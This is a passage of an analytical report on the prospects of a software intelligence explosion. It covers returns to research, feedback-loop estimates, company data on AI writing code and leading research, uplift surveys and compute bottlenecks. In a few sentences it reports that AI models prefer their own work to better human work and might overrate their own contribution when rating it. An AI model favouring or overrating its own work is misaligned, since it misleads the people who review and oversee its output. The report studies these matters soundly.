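With λ at 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, while with λ at 1.2 it takes about 0.87 times as long. In the second case, infinitely many doublings would take 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on, or about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, which is about 46 months.

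The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, but the gap between them determines how sharply. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 also give a return of 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so the acceleration is much gentler.

An intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow when AI designs better AI, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Each generation designs a better one in all three columns of the table. In the left-hand column, efficiency eventually passes any given level, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

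### Why nothing becomes infinite

The infinity in the right-hand column comes from the formula, and no real system could reach it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume for illustration that training the first AI that can do all AI research will take 10^28 arithmetic operations. After 94 doublings of efficiency, training an equally capable system would take half of one operation. The formula allows improvement to continue past this point because it keeps β the same however good the software already is.

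Davidson and Houlden correct this by putting a ceiling on software. In their model, the return to research falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. A return that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Progress would speed up until then and slow down afterward, although the software would keep improving.

The formula also assumes that an improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, developers must first build it into a new AI model, test that model and put it to work. Burtsev includes this delay in a separate mathematical model with a similar threshold. It requires a gain in capability to boost later research by more than it adds to the difficulty. If the boost is 1.2 times the added difficulty and a new AI model takes six months to develop, a small extra gain in capability takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much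 research effort is available.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate the return while people are still doing the research. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The return is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

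The best-known work of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared growth in productivity with growth in research effort, both for the United States as a whole and for particular industries. They found a return of about 0.32 for the whole economy, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. At that return, research effort has to grow almost ninefold to double productivity. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got 0.25.

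Bloom's finding that ideas are getting harder to find means only that β is positive. Progress can still accelerate into an intelligence explosion if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. Computer hardware, for example, has needed more and more research, yet its return seems to be far above 1. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, though they say this may be too high.

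Software seems to lie between the whole economy and hardware. The last column of this table shows how many times larger the research effort must become for efficiency to double. A figure below 2 would mean that progress would speed up once AI did the research.

| Field | Return to research | Growth in research needed |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | 8.7 times |
| Chess program (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
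| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Logic solvers | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

The chess figure comes from the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each proposed change and estimate how much it adds to the program's playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced them, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. The figure has a standard error of 0.15, so it is only a little over one standard error away from a return of 1.

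For each of the other four software fields, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for efficiency and a count of researchers publishing on the subject. It started with a wide range of plausible returns and adjusted it to fit that one observation. All four central estimates are above 1, but none significantly, and the range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The image-recognition figure also measures the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the feedback in the formula depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

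Even with more data, it would be hard to know what to count as research. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. If efficiency quadrupled while the first group grew eightfold and the second doubled, the return would be 0.67 by the first count and 2 by the second. Bloom and colleagues had to abandon a study of the falling price of light because they couldn't add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

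Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may also have depended on a growing supply of chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that allowing for this cuts the return to about a third, which puts it below 1. If experiments account for two thirds of the research input and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research effort by only 26 percent.

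Eth and Davidson start from the image-recognition figure of 1.4 and check it against several others. One check uses algorithms in general. In the median case, their efficiency rose by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 4, which Eth and Davidson say to take "with an especially large grain of salt". After allowing for techniques that improve a model after its main training, and for models becoming more capable as well as cheaper, they put their best guess at between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 when the supply of chips is held constant.

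The middle of that last range, in proportional terms, is exactly 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely", and their numbers don't justify a much stronger claim.

When the return is below 1, progress fades, but it can still be very fast in the first year. Suppose the return is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would be about 30 times better in under a year. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues assume that recent algorithms have become three times more efficient each year.

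### How big a software explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress would fit into such a year. They imagine that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its supply of chips stays fixed. They run many simulations, each with different values for the initial speed-up, the return to research and the distance to the limits of software.

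They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when a gain in ability or speed helps research as much as doubling the copies would. They start from 1.4 and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training add further gains | 4 |
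| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is partly a guess, and the final figure is so close to 1 that a single guess can matter. The first adjustment multiplies the return by 2, a compromise between 1.7, the estimate from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, the estimate from studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden say they put more weight on the experiments. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final figure would have been about 1.02, and almost none of the acceleration would remain.

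To allow for uncertainty, they let the return vary from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 60 percent of the values they draw from this range are above 1, so their "probably (~60%)" for acceleration reflects the range they chose and is not a separate finding.

They use a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. This is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose direct answers correspond to a speed-up of about 10. They also use a formula in which having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15.

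The limits of software are the least certain part. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, 10,000 times fewer than they assume for the AI. They think even fewer could be enough, because people learn from little data and spend much of their time on things irrelevant to their work. Their final range for the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, one of them accepted that the range should be much wider, which would make very large explosions more likely.

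The simulations give these chances, where a "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, including the contribution of extra chips.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Much of this comes from the initial speed-up rather than from acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided half of recent progress. If software progress continued at eight times its recent pace for a year, without accelerating, it would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall, which already passes the three-year mark. With their median values, each doubling at first takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, so the feedback adds little until many doublings have passed.

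The larger outcomes do depend on the feedback. Ten years of progress in one year requires a return that stays above 1 for a long time and a distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. They conclude more cautiously that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now, might be ten times as fast, and won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

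### From efficiency to capability to research

All these estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of it. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms.

They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Progress in efficiency accelerates by itself if:

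return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

A one percent gain in efficiency raises capability by some percentage, which raises research effort by some percentage, which raises efficiency again by an amount that depends on the return to research. If the resulting gain in efficiency is more than one percent, each gain leads to a larger one. If it is less, the gains shrink and die away, as in Yudkowsky's reactor when each fission causes fewer than one more on average. The simpler formula is the special case in which research effort rises by the same percentage as efficiency. The two elasticities then multiply to 1, so whether the gains grow or shrink depends only on the return to research.

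Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. They treat each point on the index as a fixed proportional step in capability. Across past models, tripling training compute has been associated with a rise of about seven points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect, since it lets a company train as though it had three times the compute.

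To calculate the return to research, they use an estimate that efficiency triples each year and assume, based on the growth in staff and chips, that research effort also triples. This gives a return of 1. Tripling efficiency adds seven points, so the loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort. That means about 15 percent more research effort for each point, or about 17 percent if the increase compounds once per point.

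The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff put their uplift from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. The uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

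Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of 0.56. An initial gain in efficiency therefore leads to a second gain about half as large, then another about a third the size of the first, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the initial gain. By this estimate, feedback could more than double the long-run pace of progress without making it self-sustaining.

### How far to trust the 9 percent

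The elasticity of 6.5 is the best measured of the three inputs, though it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training, and there is evidence that they help more at large scales. The return of 1 is much less certain, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including a tenfold yearly gain that covers the whole process of developing a model. The table shows how their result changes with these estimates if research effort still triples each year.

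| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Needed per index point | Loop strength with fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

If the highest published estimate is right, the loop is already self-sustaining, so the conclusion that it isn't depends on which estimate in this range one uses.

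The fourfold uplift, by contrast, is probably an overestimate. It is the staff's own impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also applies only to the work people do, which is one part of research. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If human work also makes up a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

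A second method doesn't use the survey. Earlier work on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent running them. If the share were 10 percent, one point would add 1.5 to 3 percent. To reach the 15 percent threshold, the share would have to be at least half. The evidence is weak because the companies don't publish this share and the trade-off estimates date from 2023. But it also suggests that the loop has been below the threshold.

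Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the response is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which gave programmers little help. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9 percent is also an average over a period when AI went from being of doubtful help to being a large help. Suppose, for illustration, that the uplift reached twofold over the first 12 points, then rose to fourfold over the last four. Each of the first 12 points would have added about 6 percent and each of the last four about 19 percent, which is above the threshold even though the average is well below it.

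A single company's figure may also understate the feedback across the field, because companies learn from each other's discoveries. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold even when each company is below it. For example, if an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a similar improvement at the same company and 0.4 at the other, the total is 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

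## How much of AI research AI systems now do

The strength of the feedback depends on how much AI already helps with AI research. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to publish. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's CSET, calls these releases "patchy" and recommends collecting the data more systematically. The evidence that AI helps is strongest for writing code and running experiments whose goals people have set, and weakest for deciding what to study.

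### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, according to Favaro and Clark. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In a securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90 percent for September 2026, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*.

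The amount of code has grown too. According to an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa, 2026), each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as the average for 2021 to 2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second. The filing puts the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Favaro and Clark write that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. They also report that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude did the judging. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging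 setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

Some of the larger claims are harder to interpret. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to a common type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Favaro and Clark list this among the jobs that nobody would have done without AI, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

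### Running experiments

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it, checks that the results are still correct, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

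Anthropic's real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast. Favaro and Clark point out that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Companies have already spent years tuning their real training code, and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. Comparing the models with each other, and with a person doing the same task, is more informative than the number 52.

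In a second test, the agents did more of the research. Anthropic asked whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model scores 90, a method that reaches 75 has recovered half of the gap.

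Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap after about a week of work, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other. They worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the computing cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents came close to solving the problem in the test, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic sells, so the company could not simply adopt it. A person would still have to find out why it stopped working at that size.

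### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful direction. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

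The 64 percent is less impressive because it covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Favaro and Clark therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

If the model's success rates stayed at roughly 64 and 20 percent in ordinary work, it would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Good researchers presumably make fewer bad decisions than that. A model could still be useful as a second opinion, especially when a researcher is stuck, but someone has to recognize when its suggestion is better.

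Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, most of them unrelated to AI research. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

### What "leads" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) combines the different kinds of work into one index. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

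The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that at level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work while a person directs it closely. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

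Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index. This bias would affect the trend less if the same model rated February and August in the same way.

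If Claude did that 26 percent of the work without supervision and gave no help with the rest, people could concentrate on the remaining 74 percent and get about 1.35 times as much done. The actual gain could be larger or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time but Claude also helps with most of the other work.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI presents similar evidence in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company says it has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, though the company also had much more compute than before.

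Success rates are more useful than running times, because agents that run for longer don't necessarily achieve more. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The results vary a lot between kinds of work. The table combines figures from the update with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

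| Kind of work | Tasks that agents complete alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Writing code can come last even though AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, because OpenAI counts only tasks that the agent finishes alone. An agent can write every line and still need a person to correct it several times. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

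These rates are much lower than benchmark results might suggest. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Favaro and Clark give 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, where tasks are messier. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may account for part of the rise since March. If researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rates will understate the progress.

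People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Those who worked on the main stage of training credited all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some of the ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another said that an idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people.

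The change over two months is small, but it is in the part of research where AI has been weakest. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

### Why people overestimate the help

None of these figures directly measures uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The best way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on real tasks in their own projects. The developers were 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

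The developers' mistake still matters, but the slowdown is out of date. Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with the tools, which have also improved a lot since then. People in a later METR survey reported a roughly twofold uplift. METR has not been able to check this with another randomised trial, because developers now find AI so useful that they don't want to be in a control group that works without it.

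In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

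METR had already criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on an earlier model. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing unsuitable. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even people who answer carefully may be answering different questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings of uplift. One is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. Another is how much faster everyone would have to work at everything to make up for losing AI. The first can be much larger than the second.

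Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on their main project, where AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, and 10 hours on dashboards and extra checks, where AI makes them 15 times as fast. Without AI, the same work would take 195 hours, nearly five times as long as a 40-hour week. But the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and checks and put all 40 hours into the main project. The real gain is therefore 5 hours' worth of progress on the project, plus whatever the dashboards and checks are worth. Anthropic tried to word its question to exclude such extras, but it is hard for people to leave them out when guessing how productive they have become.

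Greenblatt's best guess for the second kind of uplift at Anthropic in spring 2026 was about 1.55, with low confidence. An uplift of 4 would be a sign that AI was much closer to automating research than Greenblatt had thought. Experiments also need compute, so research would speed up less than labour. By Greenblatt's formula, research speed rises with the 0.55 power of the labour speed-up, so an uplift of 4 would make research about 2.1 times as fast. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which wouldn't speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

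OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of its people. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without, the agents make a team as productive as one 1.67 times as large. This also suggests a much smaller uplift than 4, even though OpenAI's staff were judging newer models. Greenblatt notes that adding people helps much less than making the existing ones faster, so the equivalent speed-up would be less than 1.67. But staff may have assumed that they could still use older agents, in which case their answers leave out part of AI's value to them.

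### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tries to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they feel. The argument starts from the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as planning and interpreting results, and that AI helps only with code. A standard formula from economics then gives:

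uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Researchers may already have all the code they can use, in which case more of it won't help. Kwa replies that they would then have written only what they needed and spent the time saved on planning and analysis, rather than producing eight times as much code. Code output would rise eightfold only if AI had made coding far more than eight times as fast, which would have freed up a lot of time for other work.

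If code can instead easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding, so AI would have to speed up coding much less to produce eight times the code. By coincidence, these effects almost cancel out when the increase is about eightfold. The first column of the table is a standard economic measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. The last column applies Kwa's formulas to the 45-fold increase in the October filing.

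| How easily code replaces other work | Code per hour, if output rises 8 times | Share of time spent coding | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (not easily) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 (easily) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The uplift is close to 2.8 in every row with eight times the code, but with 45 times it ranges from 3.7 to 12, which is too wide to be useful. The middle row would also mean that researchers became more than twice as productive in a single quarter. It seems more likely that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

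The main weakness of the original estimate is that Kwa's formula assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, when AI often uses more lines to do the same job. The developers in METR's trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of about 2.

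People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one quick check. If half of the remaining 4.4 is such code and has almost no value, the uplift falls to about 1.5, which is close to Greenblatt's guess. In an earlier post, Redwood Research had predicted this problem and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

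Kwa finds these effects plausible but doubts they are large enough to bring the uplift below 2, and estimates it at about 2.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic could resolve part of this disagreement by publishing how its researchers divide their time, which is one of the measures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends. The top row of the table is right if they now spend 17 percent of their time coding, and the bottom row is right if they spend 83 percent.

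This disagreement affects the estimated strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a loop strength of 0.56 using the survey's fourfold uplift. Using Kwa's 2.5 instead lowers it to about 0.37, and using Greenblatt's 1.55 lowers it to about 0.18. These estimates are for models from the first half of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains later evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

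### From more code to finished work

Outside the AI companies, too, activity has grown more than results. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Someone still has to decide what a program should do, test it and fix its faults before it can be released, and at Anthropic human code review has already become a bottleneck. Releasing more software also may not increase the number of people who want to use it.

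With AI agents, a researcher can test ten ideas in the time it once took to test one. This increases the amount of code written and the number of experiments run, but the next model gets better only if some of the ideas are good and the researcher can tell which ones.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its employees had already done, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

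Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build large models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. But the weaknesses it found would matter in any research. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

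## What could slow or stop the feedback

When a model can't pick out its own most important findings, research has to wait for a person to do it. Research also has to wait for chips, good data and the results of experiments. Any of these could weaken the feedback as AI takes over more of the work, even if none does yet. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data in October 2026, found no clear bottleneck over the next year.

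### Steps that AI does not speed up

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to research. Take a project that needs eight days of coding and analysis, which AI can do, and two days of decisions and checks, which it can't. If AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes two days. It goes five times as fast as before, and it will never go faster unless AI takes over some of the remaining work. Amdahl's law gives the general case:

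speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can speed up tasks that take 80 percent of a project's time, doing those tasks 10 times as fast makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and doing them 100 times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. The project can't become more than 5 times as fast, because the other 20 percent still takes as long as before. That limit rises to 10 times if AI can speed up 90 percent of the original time, and to 100 times if it can speed up 99 percent.

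Human code review could slow the feedback, and it is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose engineers used to spend one hour reviewing code for every four hours they spent writing it. If AI helps them produce eight times as much code and they review it as carefully as before, the review takes eight hours, more than the five they once spent on writing and review together. They can review less carefully or let AI do the reviewing, but a model that prefers its own work to better work by people may also approve its own mistakes.

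Deciding what to study may be harder to automate than checking code. Cunningham and colleagues list a "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck, though the evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, AI's research ideas got high ratings compared with people's. Another study let AI attempt research on its own and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In companies' own tests, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but do badly at complex debugging.

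But the human share of the work won't stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that depend on each other, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, the same chips do more research, and the human-only share shrinks. If each doubling of efficiency halved that share, from 20 percent to 10 and then 5, Amdahl's limit on the speedup would double too, from 5 to 10 and then 20. If the share stayed at 20 percent, further doublings would soon add almost no speed.

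The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the effect of AI on a field depends on three separate factors, which are the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how badly the other tasks hold up the work. Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can make up for the missing work. A team short of good judgement might compensate by testing more ideas and thinking less about which ones to test, but it would need enough chips to run the extra tests.

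### Chips for experiments

A team short of chips could think harder and test less. How far thinking can replace testing determines what happens if the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as with gas and electric heating. Complements are of little use without each other, like left and right shoes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, reaching 0 if the inputs work only in fixed proportions. The table shows how much total research effort grows if a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming experiments start out as two thirds of the research input.

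| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20 times | 1,700 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate which row is right. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make chips and people good substitutes.

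But the companies' models were also growing. Although each operation became cheaper, the price of an experiment on a model nearly as large as the company's best one rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for shoes.

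If the first estimate is right, progress can accelerate whenever the return to research is above 1. If the second is right, the supply of experiments limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and progress could keep accelerating only if new ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

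I wouldn't rely on either number. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data could hardly show companies cutting back on them as they became more expensive. The later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments suggests a very different ratio. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong.

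Companies can also learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives the same answer, they can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't remove the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

### Gains that need bigger training runs

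A company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't keep training larger models, and some improvements in algorithms help only in large training runs.

One study estimated that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the improvements responsible by undoing well-known ones in a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team couldn't test still left the total below a factor of 100.

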